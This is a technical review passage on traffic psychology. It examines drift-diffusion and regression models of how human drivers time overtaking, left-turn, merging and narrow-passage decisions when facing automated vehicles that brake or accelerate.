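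*Now or never* avoided most of these problems by giving participants one key for accepting the gap and another for rejecting it. Only six of 8,640 trials had no response. But the participants were not driving, and a bad decision had no consequences.

Sevenster's method needs only the positions of the vehicles, so it could in principle work with recordings of real traffic. Researchers would first have to establish that the driver wanted to overtake, and the method probably does not suit flying overtakes. Bontje and colleagues, whose search last ran in October 2026, list no publication that timed overtaking decisions on a real road. Seven of their 28 publications used real-traffic data or compared their results with it, mostly to study braking, car following and collision avoidance. Braking is easier to time because the driver's response is a recorded event. The only one of the seven on gap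 acceptance modelled when the driver reached the conflict point.

### Twenty-five drivers and two gaps

Sevenster and colleagues tested their method on 15 men and 10 women aged 19 to 58, with an average age of 26. Each drove 28 short routes in a simulator, with three chances to overtake per route, which gave 84 decisions per person. The speed limit was 80 km/h, and the lead vehicle drove at 30 km/h to make participants want to pass.

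The platoon that held the participants back travelled at 45 km/h. After its last vehicle passed, the oncoming car appeared 160 or 220 m away, initially stationary. The researchers excluded one participant, who had not swerved in a quarter of the decisions.

Alongside their equation for the choice itself, Sevenster and colleagues estimated one for response times:

response time in s = 2.456 + 0.00424 × distance in m − 0.0918 × ego speed in m/s − 0.662 if the driver goes

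At 10 m/s and 160 m, this gives 1.55 seconds for accepting the gap and 2.22 seconds for rejecting it. Each extra 10 m adds 42 milliseconds, so at 220 m the times are 1.81 and 2.47 seconds. Each extra metre per second of ego speed takes off 92 milliseconds. The coefficients also imply that response times had a standard deviation of about one second, so distance and speed account for only a small part of the variation.

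Drivers also changed speed while deciding. Averaged over the two distances, those who accepted gained about 2.9 m/s (11 km/h) between the start and end of the measured decision, and those who rejected lost about 1.1 m/s. Sevenster and her co-authors suggest that small unintended changes in speed may have influenced the decision, or that drivers may have begun to act on the option they favoured before settling on it. They prefer the view that deciding and acting overlap, as other researchers have found when people move a mouse or reach for an object while choosing.

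Another possibility is that many of these drivers committed well before they crossed the lane divider, in which case the method overstates how long they took to decide. Gaining 2.9 m/s in about 1.7 seconds takes an average acceleration of 1.7 m/s², which is a lot for someone still undecided behind a slow vehicle. This matters for AVs because a change of speed that seems to happen during the decision may come after it.

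### Why faster drivers decided sooner

Sevenster and colleagues suggest that drivers responded faster to the nearer car because its distance was easier to judge. This doesn't explain the effect of the driver's own speed, which they propose is due to urgency, since a faster driver has less time before the gap closes.

Urgency could explain both effects. While the oncoming car stands still, the TTA is the distance divided by the ego vehicle's speed. At 10 m/s, an extra 10 m adds one second to the TTA and 42 milliseconds to the response time. At 190 m, speeding up from 10 to 11 m/s shortens the TTA by 1.7 seconds and the response time by 92 milliseconds, or 53 milliseconds per second of TTA. The two rates are close, as expected if drivers adjust to the time available, but the comparison is rough because the oncoming car soon began to move.

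But speed could also shorten the measured time because the clock stops when the car reaches the lane divider. At the same steering angle, a faster car moves sideways faster and gets there sooner. If the sideways movement takes 1 second at 10 m/s, it takes 0.91 seconds at 11 m/s. This difference of 90 milliseconds almost exactly matches the measured effect, even if the driver decided no faster. Nobody has reported how long the sideways movement lasted, and drivers may steer more gently at speed, so this is only a possibility. Drivers who already intended to overtake may also have driven faster and responded sooner. In the later overtaking experiment with AVs, where initial speeds varied less, the effect of ego speed was small and had opposite signs for accepted and rejected gaps.

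The merging videos are a better test of urgency because participants respond by pressing a key, which takes no longer at high speed. Zgonnikov and colleagues varied the distance to the approaching vehicle and its TTA separately, and gave participants either four or six seconds before the merging lane ended. Participants took longer to reject a gap when the TTA was longer and when they had more time in the lane. Acceptances also slowed, but only slightly, and the time left in the lane affected them only at the longer TTA. At equal TTA, a larger distance made acceptances slightly faster and rejections slower.

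Distance and TTA increased together in Sevenster's experiment, so these results suggest that the extra 42 milliseconds per 10 m came from the longer TTA. The results mostly support the urgency explanation, but the lane was 132 m long in every video, so the shorter time limit also meant a higher speed (33 instead of 22 m/s), which could have had its own effect.

### Why rejections take longer

Drivers took about 0.7 seconds longer to reject a gap than to accept it. Sevenster and colleagues considered two possible explanations. Participants had waited behind a slow vehicle until six cars had passed, so going may have become their default. The difference may instead come from using different signs to mark the end of an acceptance and the end of a rejection.

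The second reason evidently doesn't fully explain why people are slower to reject gaps. In the merging videos, both answers used the same kind of key press, and acceptances were still 0.69 seconds faster. This is close to Sevenster's figure, but the match may be a coincidence because the tasks were very different, and it doesn't prove that the signs used in overtaking were accurate. The differences were larger, at 1.02 and 1.15 seconds, in the two AV experiments, which also used unequal signs.

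Other explanations remain besides a bias towards going. In most of these tasks the gap shrinks while the driver thinks, so the case for going is strongest at the start. An unbiased driver who hesitates will usually end up staying, so late acceptances will be rare. The driver also has a deadline for going but not for staying. In *Now or never*, Zgonnikov and his co-authors consider both this and a default towards merging, since a driver in a merging lane has to merge eventually.

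An oncoming AV that brakes could help to explain why drivers take different amounts of time to accept and reject gaps. If the gap stops shrinking, or grows, a late decision to go becomes easier to justify. The difference in decision time should then narrow if the shrinking gap causes it, and persist if drivers favour going from the outset.

Using signs that trail the decision by different amounts is a problem for model fitting even if it explains only part of the difference. The two AV studies fitted models that use the same non-decision time for both choices. If the peak of the swerve trails the real decision by 0.3 seconds more than the acceleration threshold does, no parameter obviously accounts for the extra delay, and the fit may instead produce a stronger bias towards going than drivers really have.

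## A model in which the decision takes time

A drift-diffusion model predicts a person's choice and response time together. Psychologists have used such models since 1978, mostly for quick laboratory choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the model, each moment of watching gives the person a small, unreliable piece of evidence. The person adds up these pieces and answers once the total favours one answer strongly enough.

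Bontje and colleagues trace the first use of this idea in traffic to a 2014 model of braking. In 2022, Zgonnikov and colleagues adapted it to drivers turning left in front of an oncoming car.

### Evidence that changes as the car approaches

Let x be the evidence that the driver has gathered so far. Positive values favour going and negative values favour waiting. The starting point is zero in this version of the model, so the driver has no preference before seeing the car. From then on, x changes according to

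dx = s(t) dt + dW

s(t) = α × (TTA(t) + β × d(t) − θ)

Here t is the time since the car appeared, d is its distance in metres, and s is the drift rate, the average speed and direction in which the evidence moves. The last term in the first equation, dW, is random noise.

In a computer simulation of the first equation with steps of a hundredth of a second, each step adds s ÷ 100 to the evidence, plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a drift rate of 2.6, the systematic part of a step is only 0.026, so the noise often pushes the evidence the wrong way. But much of the noise cancels out over time. If the drift rate stayed at 2.6 for a second, the systematic part would add up to 2.6, while the total noise would have a standard deviation of 1.

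In the moving-dots task, the drift rate is constant because the dots keep moving in the same way, but an approaching car gives the driver different evidence at every moment. *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) modelled how 20 people in virtual-reality headsets decided when to cross in front of a car. Its drift rate depends on the car's TTA and on how fast the TTA is changing. The model also caps the drift rate, because the TTA of a stopped car is infinite, and an infinite drift rate would make every simulated pedestrian step out the instant the car stopped, whereas real pedestrians hesitate. The left-turn model has no such cap. It doesn't need one for a car at constant speed, but it would for an AV that braked to a standstill.

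The parameter β sets how many seconds of TTA are equivalent to one metre of distance. Without it, the model would treat a slow, nearby car and a fast, distant one as equivalent whenever their TTAs matched, but people do not. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, found that pedestrians crossed sooner in front of the faster, more distant car. α sets how strongly the gap moves the evidence relative to the noise. If α is zero, the driver chooses at random regardless of the gap.

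Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, an earlier version of *How Sure is the Driver?*, fitted a model of this kind to 17 drivers. They estimated α = 1.12, β = 0.109 and θ = 14.0, which gives the following drift rates for the four situations in their experiment:

| Distance | TTA | Drift rate at the start | Evidence turns towards waiting after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 5.5 s | −1.0 | at once |
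| 70 m | 6.5 s | 0.1 | 0.06 s |
| 90 m | 5.5 s | 1.5 | 0.5 s |
| 90 m | 6.5 s | 2.6 | 0.9 s |

In the last row, the car approaches at 13.8 m/s, so TTA + β × d falls by 2.5 every second. It starts 2.3 above θ and reaches θ after 0.9 seconds. After that, the evidence favours waiting, so late decisions to go are rare in the model.

### What becomes of the critical gap

The model's equivalent of the critical gap is θ, the value of TTA + β × d at which the evidence changes direction. When θ is 14.0, the evidence changes direction at a TTA of 4.2 seconds if the distance is 90 m and at 6.4 seconds if it is 70 m, so this value does not mean that drivers want a 14-second gap. Drivers in the model trade distance against time, much as drivers in Sevenster's logistic regression trade distance against their own speed.

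In the drift-diffusion model, a driver usually rejects a gap that is slightly too short but sometimes accepts it because of noise. Random errors of perception have the same effect in Sharma's model, but in the drift-diffusion model the noise builds up during the decision.

θ is also slightly smaller than the critical gap as researchers usually measure it, the gap that drivers accept half the time. Suppose that a driver sees a gap exactly equal to θ. The gap shrinks immediately, so all the evidence that follows favours waiting, and the driver goes less than half the time. Pekkanen and his co-authors accordingly describe the threshold in their own model as only loosely analogous to the critical gap. If the gap shrinks by 2.5 per second and the driver watches for half a second, it has to start about 0.6 above θ for the evidence on the two sides to cancel out.

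If an oncoming AV slows down early, the gap shrinks less during the decision, and the gap that drivers accept half the time moves closer to θ. Drivers would then seem to have a smaller critical gap in front of AVs, even though θ had not changed.

The model's main advantage over a critical-gap model is that the same few parameters determine both the choice and its timing. Decisions become slower and less consistent as the drift rate approaches zero. Response times therefore provide information about how drivers see the gap that a record of accepted and rejected gaps would not contain. The model also recalculates the gap at every moment, so the drift rate changes as soon as an AV brakes.

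### Boundaries that shrink

The decision ends when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, +b for going or −b for waiting. Higher boundaries make the driver slower to decide but more consistent, because a short run of noise is less likely to cause a wrong choice.

In most laboratory models the boundaries are constant. Zgonnikov and his co-authors argued that a driver at an intersection needs something else. When the TTA is long, there is no hurry, and the driver can gather as much evidence as necessary. When it is short, the driver has to decide quickly, since a late decision to go would leave too little time for the turn. They represented this urgency with boundaries that shrink as the TTA falls:

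b(t) = b₀ ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (TTA(t) − τ)))

The boundary is close to its maximum, b₀, when the TTA is much longer than τ. It is half of b₀ when the TTA equals τ, and it approaches zero as the car arrives. The parameter k sets how abruptly it falls. With b₀ = 1.5, k = 1 and τ = 4 (values chosen only for illustration), a driver who first sees the car at a TTA of 6 seconds needs 1.32 units of evidence at that moment and 1.10 one second later. A driver who first sees the car at a TTA of 4 seconds needs 0.75 units at that moment and 0.40 one second later.

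A longer TTA therefore provides stronger evidence, which speeds up a decision to go, but also raises the boundary, which slows it down. With constant boundaries, only the first effect would exist.

Shrinking boundaries are one way to model urgency. Bontje and colleagues point out that a model in which the driver gives evidence more weight as time passes can behave similarly, so a better fit with shrinking boundaries doesn't prove that drivers come to need less evidence.

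The model's response time is the time until the evidence reaches a boundary plus a non-decision time, which varies from one turn to the next around an average. The complete model has eight parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| α | influence of the gap relative to noise | choices follow the gap more closely |
| β | seconds of TTA that one metre is worth | distance matters more |
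| θ | gap at which the evidence changes direction | drivers accept fewer gaps |
| b₀ | maximum boundary | slower, more consistent decisions |
| k | steepness of the boundary's fall | a more sudden fall around τ |
| τ | TTA at which the boundary is half its maximum | urgency sets in earlier |
| μ | average non-decision time | every response comes later |
| σ | variation in non-decision time | response times are more spread out |

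Only the total non-decision time affects the response time in the model, so fitting the model to response times does not show how much of it comes before the driver begins to weigh the evidence and how much comes after. The split matters when an AV brakes as soon as it comes into view. A driver who takes 0.3 seconds to notice the car misses the first 0.3 seconds of braking, but a driver who notices it immediately and takes 0.3 seconds to move a foot does not.

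The model also assumes that the driver stops deciding at the boundary. Zgonnikov and colleagues estimated that drivers might have changed their minds after starting to accelerate in up to 15% of "go" trials, although they could not distinguish this from drivers inching forward while waiting. Bontje and Zgonnikov found more direct evidence that drivers keep evaluating the gap. After each turn, they asked participants to rate their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5. A model in which evidence kept building up for a second after the decision reproduced the ratings with a typical error of 0.11 points, compared with 0.40 points when the evidence stopped at the boundary. A driver who keeps gathering evidence could notice an AV's late braking, but a model that ends at the boundary cannot change a "wait" into a "go".

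### Sixteen drivers and nine situations

To test the model, Zgonnikov and colleagues combined their three distances, 90, 120 and 150 m, with TTAs of 4, 5 and 6 seconds. The oncoming cars in these nine situations travelled at 15 m/s (54 km/h) to 37.5 m/s (135 km/h). Each participant had 120 left turns to make. After excluding turns in which the driver had not stopped fully or the response time was unusable, the researchers analysed 1,878 turns.

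Drivers were more likely to go when the TTA was longer and when the distance was greater. If two cars have the same TTA, the one farther away must be faster. Drivers were therefore more willing to turn in front of the faster car, even though a mistake there would be more dangerous.

Response times, which the researchers had only for "go" decisions, increased with TTA, and there was no evidence that they changed with distance. The effect of TTA appears to have been small. The intercept of the regression is negative, which suggests that the researchers used the logarithm of the response time. If so, the typical response took just over half a second and was only about 5%, or 0.03 seconds, longer at the longest TTA than at the shortest. Zgonnikov and his co-authors expected constant boundaries to produce quicker decisions at longer TTAs, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.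 Still, such a small difference is weak support for the two extra parameters, k and τ.

The model was fitted separately to each driver, using about 117 turns and 55 response times per person. Distance hardly affected participant 14, whereas participants 10 and 13 seemed to decide mostly by distance and to pay little attention to TTA. The model reproduced both kinds of behaviour and captured the response times of all 16 drivers, but it did not describe participant 16's choices well.

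The researchers also fitted the model to an average driver. Pooling everyone's response times would have mixed the variation between drivers with the variation within each driver, so they calculated quantiles of each driver's response times and averaged each quantile across drivers. The model matched the resulting distribution in eight of the nine situations. In the ninth, with the car 90 m and 4 seconds away, the 16 drivers went only 11 times in total, too few to construct a distribution.

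Two simpler models with constant boundaries, one with a constant drift rate and the other with a changing drift rate, predicted the choices just as accurately. Neither reproduced the increase in response times with TTA. Without the response times, Zgonnikov and colleagues would have had no reason to prefer the more complicated model.

They concluded that both the changing drift rate and the shrinking boundaries are essential. The comparison supports the boundaries better than the drift rate, because it did not include a model with a constant drift rate and shrinking boundaries, which might also have explained the response times. This leaves the evidence incomplete for the assumption that matters most for AVs, that drivers update their view of the gap while they decide. The cars in the experiment never changed speed, so a driver who judged the gap once, at the start, could have behaved much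 like one who kept watching it.

The shape of the boundary has also changed between studies. Bontje and Zgonnikov's drivers each made 80 left turns and pressed a button whether they decided to go or wait. Their response times increased with distance as well as with TTA. For decisions to go, each extra second of TTA added 0.12 seconds and each extra 10 m added 0.07 seconds. Bontje and Zgonnikov therefore made the boundary depend on TTA + β × d instead of on TTA alone. They also replaced τ with θ, which reduced the number of parameters to seven. In the later experiments with AVs, covered in the next sections, constant boundaries did as well as shrinking ones.

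### Whether eight parameters can fit anything

The experiment gives nine probabilities of going and nine average response times for the average driver, so a close fit from a model with eight adjustable parameters isn't very surprising. The full distributions of response times are a harder test, but the researchers chose the form of the boundary to suit the kind of pattern they found.

Zgonnikov and colleagues answered the objection with cross-validation, which tests a model on data it was not fitted to. They fitted the model to the average driver's behaviour in eight of the nine situations, predicted the probability of going and the average response time in the ninth, and repeated this until each situation had been left out once. The predictions matched the data, though less closely than when the model was fitted to all nine situations.

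The model predicted response times worst for the car that was 150 m and 4 seconds away, travelling at 135 km/h. The researchers considered this a sign of some overfitting, meaning that the model had partly adapted to peculiarities of the data, and suggested that this speed is close to the limit of what the model can handle. The other predictions changed little when they left out this situation.

This is evidence against the objection, but the test was fairly easy. Every distance and TTA in the removed situations also appeared, in other combinations, in the situations used to fit the model. The drivers were the same, and the car always kept a constant speed. The researchers ran the test only for the average driver, so it doesn't show whether the individual fits would predict what a particular driver does in a new situation.

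Pekkanen and colleagues estimated a related model's parameters from the 20 pedestrians in the zebra-crossing experiment, then applied the model to 40 other people, who walked between two approaching cars in a room-sized simulator. They changed only two of the parameters. For cars that slowed down to let the pedestrian cross, the predicted average crossing times were off by 0.44 seconds on average, compared with 0.47 seconds in the first experiment. But the model fitted far worse without one of the two changes, which was needed because people in the second experiment sometimes set off just before the first car had passed.

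Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions*, tested the eight-parameter model. In their online experiment, 135 people watched videos of approaching cars and pressed one key to cross and another to wait. The 21 situations had TTAs from 2 to 8 seconds and speeds of 20, 40 and 60 km/h. The researchers compared the model with two six-parameter versions that had constant boundaries. They also fitted models that ignored the car's motion and estimated new values for each situation, which had between 63 and 105 parameters.

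The eight-parameter model was the best of the three that used the car's motion. However, the models with separate values for each situation scored best on two of the three measures of fit, even though two of the three penalise extra parameters. This would not have happened if the eight-parameter model could fit any data. In the separate estimates, the drift rate increased with TTA, as the formula assumes, but the boundaries were lowest at intermediate TTAs and higher at short and long ones. The formula for shrinking boundaries cannot produce this pattern, because its boundary always rises with TTA. Bontje and colleagues report the same U shape for drivers deciding whether to stop at a yellow light.

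So the model is less flexible than the objection suggests, and it predicts average behaviour in similar situations reasonably well, but its individual parameters are harder to trust. Some of Pekkanen's parameters had a correlation of up to 0.92, so a change in one could almost compensate for a change in another. Giles and colleagues got slightly different values when they repeated their fits from different starting points. Bontje and Zgonnikov estimated an average non-decision time of 1.51 seconds, although their regression implies that a typical decision to go took only about 1.65 seconds in total. That would leave the driver little more than a tenth of a second to judge the gap, which is hard to believe.

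This makes it hard to use θ to find out whether drivers accept smaller gaps in front of AVs. With Bontje and Zgonnikov's estimates and a car 80 m away, lowering θ from 14 to 13 has the same effect on the initial drift rate as raising β from 0.109 to about 0.122. Lowering θ would mean that drivers had become less cautious, and raising β that they gave more weight to distance. In an experiment with distances of only 70 and 90 m, the two changes would be almost impossible to tell apart.

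## Left turns in front of an automated vehicle that changes speed

Researchers need an oncoming car that changes speed to tell whether drivers keep watching a gap or judge it once. In 2024, Zgonnikov and colleagues repeated their left-turn task with an AV that changed speed while the driver was deciding. Participants knew that every oncoming vehicle was automated, so the results show the effect of the AV's motion, not of believing that a vehicle is automated.

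### Five ways of approaching the junction

Nineteen people aged 22 to 28, 16 of them men, each drove ten routes with 24 left turns per route. When the truck ahead moved off, the AV appeared 80 m away. It was travelling at either 17.8 m/s (64 km/h), with a time to arrival of 4.5 seconds, or 14.5 m/s (52 km/h), with a time to arrival of 5.5 seconds.

In four turns per route, the AV was either very close and fast or far away and slow, so that participants would not settle into always going or always staying. The other 200 turns per person, 3,800 in all, combined the two speeds with five speed profiles. The AV always held its speed for the first 0.25 seconds. In one profile it then kept that speed, and in the other four it changed speed at 4 m/s² over the next two seconds. In a deceleration nudge it braked for one second and then accelerated for one second, and in a long deceleration it braked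 for both. In the remaining two profiles it either accelerated for one second and then braked for one second, or accelerated for both.

The TTAs and arrival times below follow from the profiles and apply to the faster AV. The probabilities are derived from the researchers' logistic regression for a typical participant.

| AV's movement | TTA after 1.25 s | AV arrives after | P(go), 4.5 s start | P(go), 5.5 s start |
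|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long deceleration | 4.3 s | 7.1 s | 60% | 90% |
| Deceleration nudge | 4.3 s | 4.7 s | 35% | 77% |
| Constant speed | 3.2 s | 4.5 s | 25% | 67% |
| Acceleration nudge | 2.6 s | 4.3 s | 22% | 64% |
| Long acceleration | 2.6 s | 3.5 s | 13% | 48% |

In the regression, each extra second of starting TTA adds 1.82 to the log-odds of going. A deceleration nudge adds 0.50, a long deceleration adds 1.50, and a long acceleration subtracts 0.78. The coefficient for the acceleration nudge, −0.13, is too close to zero to count as an effect.

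The nudge and the long deceleration are identical for the first 1.25 seconds, yet the long deceleration had three times the effect. Some drivers must therefore have responded to what the AV did after that point, rather than judging the gap once at the start, although the average decision to go took only about 0.6 seconds. They may have decided late or changed their minds, since the researchers counted a turn as "go" whenever the participant crossed before the AV.

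A deceleration nudge puts the AV 4 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which delays it by 0.22 seconds at the higher speed and 0.28 at the lower one. Drivers responded as they would have to 0.27 extra seconds of starting TTA (0.50 ÷ 1.82). On average, their response roughly matched the real delay, but the 0.50 has a standard error of 0.14, so the true equivalent could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.43 seconds. The long deceleration delayed the AV by 2.6 or 5.3 seconds, depending on its speed, but drivers responded as if they had gained only 0.8 seconds. Most of them had probably decided before the AV had slowed much.

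The acceleration nudge may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Speeding up shortens the TTA by less than slowing down by the same amount lengthens it. For the faster AV, a second of braking made the TTA 1.1 seconds longer, and a second of accelerating made it 0.7 seconds shorter. A driver who attended only to TTA would therefore respond about two-thirds as strongly to the acceleration nudge as to the deceleration nudge, which would give a coefficient of about −0.3. The estimate of −0.13 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is compatible with both −0.3 and zero.

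Deceleration nudges did not measurably change how long drivers took to decide. With long decelerations, drivers took an average of 0.26 seconds longer to decide to go, mostly when the AV started at the lower speed. With all the other profiles, decisions to go took about as long at a TTA of 5.5 seconds as at 4.5 seconds.

Participants could also press a button whenever they found the AV's behaviour confusing, weird or unintuitive. According to the regression, a typical participant who waited for the slower AV to pass would press it in 3% of turns if the AV kept its speed, 6% if it performed a deceleration nudge and 47% if it braked for the full two seconds. Drivers who turned in front of the AV pressed it much less often. Those who waited had some reason to be annoyed, because the slower AV dropped to 23 km/h without stopping and took almost 11 seconds to arrive instead of 5.5.

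### Eight versions of the model

Zgonnikov and his co-authors then asked which features the drift-diffusion model needs to reproduce this behaviour. They built eight versions of the 2022 left-turn model by varying three of its parts. The evidence could start at zero or closer to one of the boundaries, the boundaries could be constant or shrink as the TTA falls, and the drift rate could include or omit a separate term for the AV's acceleration.

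They compared the models by their Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). A lower BIC is better, and each extra parameter added a penalty of about 7.5 points.

| Starting point | Acceleration term | BIC, constant boundaries | BIC, shrinking boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | no | 5050 | 5072 |
| Free | no | 4610 | 4622 |
| Zero | yes | 5063 | 5090 |
| Free | yes | 4620 | 4638 |

A free starting point lowered the BIC by at least 440 points in every comparison, and its estimated value was always close to the boundary for going. The other two features raised the BIC slightly. Adding the acceleration term raised it by 10 to 18 points, more than the penalty for one parameter. Setting the term's coefficient to zero gives the same fit as leaving the term out, so the increase should not exceed that penalty. The fitting software must have stopped a little short of the best solution, so differences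 of about ten points mean little.

The nonzero starting point improved the model's predictions of decision times. Models that started at zero predicted the probability of going more accurately, but they overestimated the time drivers took to decide to go by about 0.3 seconds, compared with an actual average of about 0.6 seconds. They also needed an average non-decision time close to zero, which is implausible because drivers need time to see a car and move a foot.

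Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that participants were biased towards going because they were told to turn left every time. Late presses of the "stay" button could also have contributed. However, the model fits excluded participants who had pressed the accelerator before seeing the AV, and including them might have made the bias larger.

Unlike in 2022, drivers generally took no longer to decide to go at longer TTAs, so there was little for the shrinking boundaries to explain. The researchers also point out that the 2022 experiment used longer distances and did not time decisions to stay, so its data constrained the boundaries less.

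### A nudge in the model

The best model has constant boundaries, a free starting point and no acceleration term. Its drift rate is

s = 0.55 × (TTA + 0.005 × distance − 6.8)

Suppose the AV starts with a TTA of 4.5 seconds. After 1.25 seconds, it is 57.8 m away with a TTA of 3.24 seconds if it has kept its speed, or 59.8 m away with a TTA of 4.33 seconds if it has been braking for a nudge.

constant speed: 0.55 × (3.24 + 0.005 × 57.8 − 6.8) = −1.8

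deceleration nudge: 0.55 × (4.33 + 0.005 × 59.8 − 6.8) = −1.2

The evidence favours staying in both cases. The nudge slows its movement towards staying, which gives noise more time to carry it to the boundary for going. The nudge adds about 0.29 units of evidence for a driver who is still undecided at 1.25 seconds, but only about 0.03 for a driver who stopped gathering evidence at 0.6 seconds.

The boundaries are at +1.3 for going and −1.3 for staying, and the evidence starts at 0.67 × 1.3 = 0.87. It has to rise by only 0.43 to reach the go boundary, but fall by 2.17 to reach the stay boundary. This is why the model can predict many turns even though its drift rate is negative from the start. For the slower AV, the drift rate begins at about −0.5. If the drift rate stayed at that value, the evidence would reach the go boundary before the stay boundary in more than 60% of turns, compared with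 about a fifth if the evidence started from zero.

As a result, θ is a poorer guide to the critical gap in this model than in the 2022 version. With θ at 6.8, the evidence at 80 m changes direction at a TTA of 6.4 seconds, but according to the regression, drivers facing an AV at constant speed accepted the gap half the time at a TTA of 5.1 seconds. The starting point accounts for the difference. If one study estimates θ with a free starting point and another fixes the starting point at zero, a difference between their values of θ does not show that drivers want different gaps.

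The small weight on distance is also uninformative because every AV in the analysis started 80 m away, which made it hard to separate the effect of distance from that of TTA.

### Predicting the nudges

The researchers fitted all eight models to 1,782 trials with constant speed, long acceleration or long deceleration. They then compared the predictions with 1,205 nudge trials, which they had not used for fitting.

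The best model correctly predicted that deceleration nudges would make drivers more likely to go, that decisions to go would be much faster than decisions to stay, and that decisions to stay would take longer at the longer TTA. Zgonnikov and his co-authors judged that it matched 19 of the 20 distributions of response times, counting the trials used for fitting. One of these had two peaks because, when the slower AV braked for two seconds, most drivers who went did so within the first second, but a few went much later. In the model, noise had first pushed the late drivers' evidence towards staying, and the evidence then reversed as the AV continued to slow.

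The model failed on decisions to stay during a deceleration nudge, predicting that they would take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer than they did, on an average of 1.6 seconds. For the slower AV, it also predicted a second peak in decision times at around two seconds. Few simulated drivers commit to staying while the AV is braking, and many do so when it speeds up again. Real drivers often committed early, despite the braking. The slow button press cannot explain this error, because it would make the measured times longer.

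This was a harder test than the one in 2022, which used only constant speeds, but the trials used to fit the model already covered much of each nudge. The first 1.25 seconds of a deceleration nudge also occur in a long deceleration, which was among those trials. The new part was the one second in which the AV regains its speed, and the model's errors come from that part. The participants were also the same 19 people, whom the researchers treated as a single average driver.

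### Whether braking needs a term of its own

The left-turn results suggest that drivers respond to braking only because it lengthens the TTA, whereas pedestrians seem to respond to the braking itself. Pekkanen and colleagues included a term in their pedestrian model for the rate at which the TTA changes. When a car keeps its speed, its TTA falls by one second every second, and the term is zero. When the car brakes, the TTA falls more slowly or grows, and the term makes crossing more attractive.

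In the zebra-crossing experiment, adding this term improved the model's log-likelihood from −417.6 to −400.9, a large gain for one parameter. The gain was only 4.4 in a version without a separate effect of distance, so the estimated importance of braking depends partly on the model's other terms. The term's estimated coefficient was 0.59. If left-turning drivers responded as those pedestrians did, the faster AV would seem about 0.56 seconds further away as soon as it began a deceleration nudge, before its speed had changed noticeably.

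Zgonnikov and his co-authors suggest several explanations for the difference. The simulator's image may have been too crude to show the braking, and 80 m is further than in most pedestrian experiments. Small changes of speed might affect a driver only through the TTA, while strong, long braking gives a clear signal to go. They also say the accelerations in their experiment were lower than in the pedestrian ones, but this does not fit the numbers. Based on the starting speeds and stopping points that Pekkanen and his co-authors list, the cars in the zebra-crossing experiment braked at 0.5 to 4.1 m/s², and the AV braked at 4 m/s².

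How long the braking lasted seems a better explanation. The cars that yielded to pedestrians braked until they stopped, which took at least three seconds, and many pedestrians crossed only when the car had nearly stopped. The AV braked for one or two seconds, and most drivers who turned had decided within the first second. Braking was also a more reliable sign that the car would stop at the zebra crossing, where the car stopped in eight of the ten scenarios in which it braked. In the left-turn experiment, half of the AVs that began to brake sped up again a second later, and none stopped. Participants who noticed this over 200 turns would have had good reason to ignore braking and watch only the gap.

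The choice of trials may also have hidden an effect. In long decelerations and long accelerations, the AV's acceleration and its TTA always influence the driver in the same direction, so a model can attribute the result to either one. The two cues conflict in the second half of a deceleration nudge, when the AV is accelerating but its TTA is still longer than it would be at constant speed. Those trials are the best for separating the cues, but the researchers had set them aside for testing rather than fitting.

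Tzigieras (2025) found that pedestrians' judgments of whether an approaching vehicle was stopping depended on its speed and TTA as well as its braking. A model based on TTA is probably enough for an AV that changes speed briefly, but the pedestrian studies are a reason to test an acceleration term again for one that yields by stopping.

### Narrow passages

Drivers face a similar choice when parked vehicles on both sides leave room for only one car. Neither driver has priority, and as *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* explains, they have to negotiate who goes first.

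Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, had 31 people drive towards such a passage in a simulator while an AV approached from the other side. To give way, the AV slowed from 30 km/h to 15 km/h and later to a stop, braking at 2 m/s². In some encounters it also moved one metre towards the edge of the road, showed a green arrow on a display at its front, or did both. Drivers took longest to decide when the AV only slowed down, and decided fastest when it also moved over and showed the arrow.

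Rettenmaier and Bengler attribute the slow decisions to how little the AV's image changes when it approaches head-on. The driver's own speed also weakens this cue, as it does in overtaking, where Mohammad, Zgonnikov and Farah found that brief decelerations had no significant effect on decisions. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 km/h, a second of braking at 2 m/s² reduces the closing speed by only 12%, compared with 22% or 28% for a second of braking in the left-turn experiment.

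A sideways movement is easier to see than a change in speed. In *Communication via motion* (2021), an earlier simulator experiment with 34 drivers, drivers passed sooner and crashed less often when the AV moved sideways as well as adjusting its speed. The drift-diffusion models of left turns cannot represent this signal, because moving a metre to the side barely changes a car's distance or TTA.

In *Analyzing Driver Decision-Making in Narrow Passages*, Miller, Zgonnikov and colleagues removed the changes of speed and studied the decision alone. Participants watched videos of a vehicle approaching the passage at 25 or 50 km/h, with a TTA of 4, 6 or 8 seconds, and pressed one key to drive and another to wait. The vehicle was automated in some videos and manually driven in others, but participants responded almost the same way to both.

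Van Waveren, a co-author of the review by Bontje and colleagues, modelled these data in a master's thesis also called *Knowing When to Move* (2026). The thesis covers 36 participants in a laboratory and 175 online. The best-fitting models had estimated starting points of 0.06 for the laboratory group and −0.003 for the online group, so the evidence started almost exactly halfway between the boundaries. Drivers who meet an oncoming vehicle therefore do not always have a strong bias towards going. The bias may arise in tasks where the driver is expected to go eventually, such as a left turn or a merge, or it may partly reflect how researchers time the decision to stay.

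The thesis also compared two versions of the drift rate, one combining TTA with distance, like the left-turn model, and the other combining TTA with the oncoming vehicle's speed. The version with speed fitted better in both groups, by 163 BIC points in the laboratory and 644 online. As in the 2022 left turns, drivers were more willing to go in front of the faster, more distant of two vehicles with the same TTA. The two versions describe much the same behaviour as long as the vehicle travels at a constant speed.

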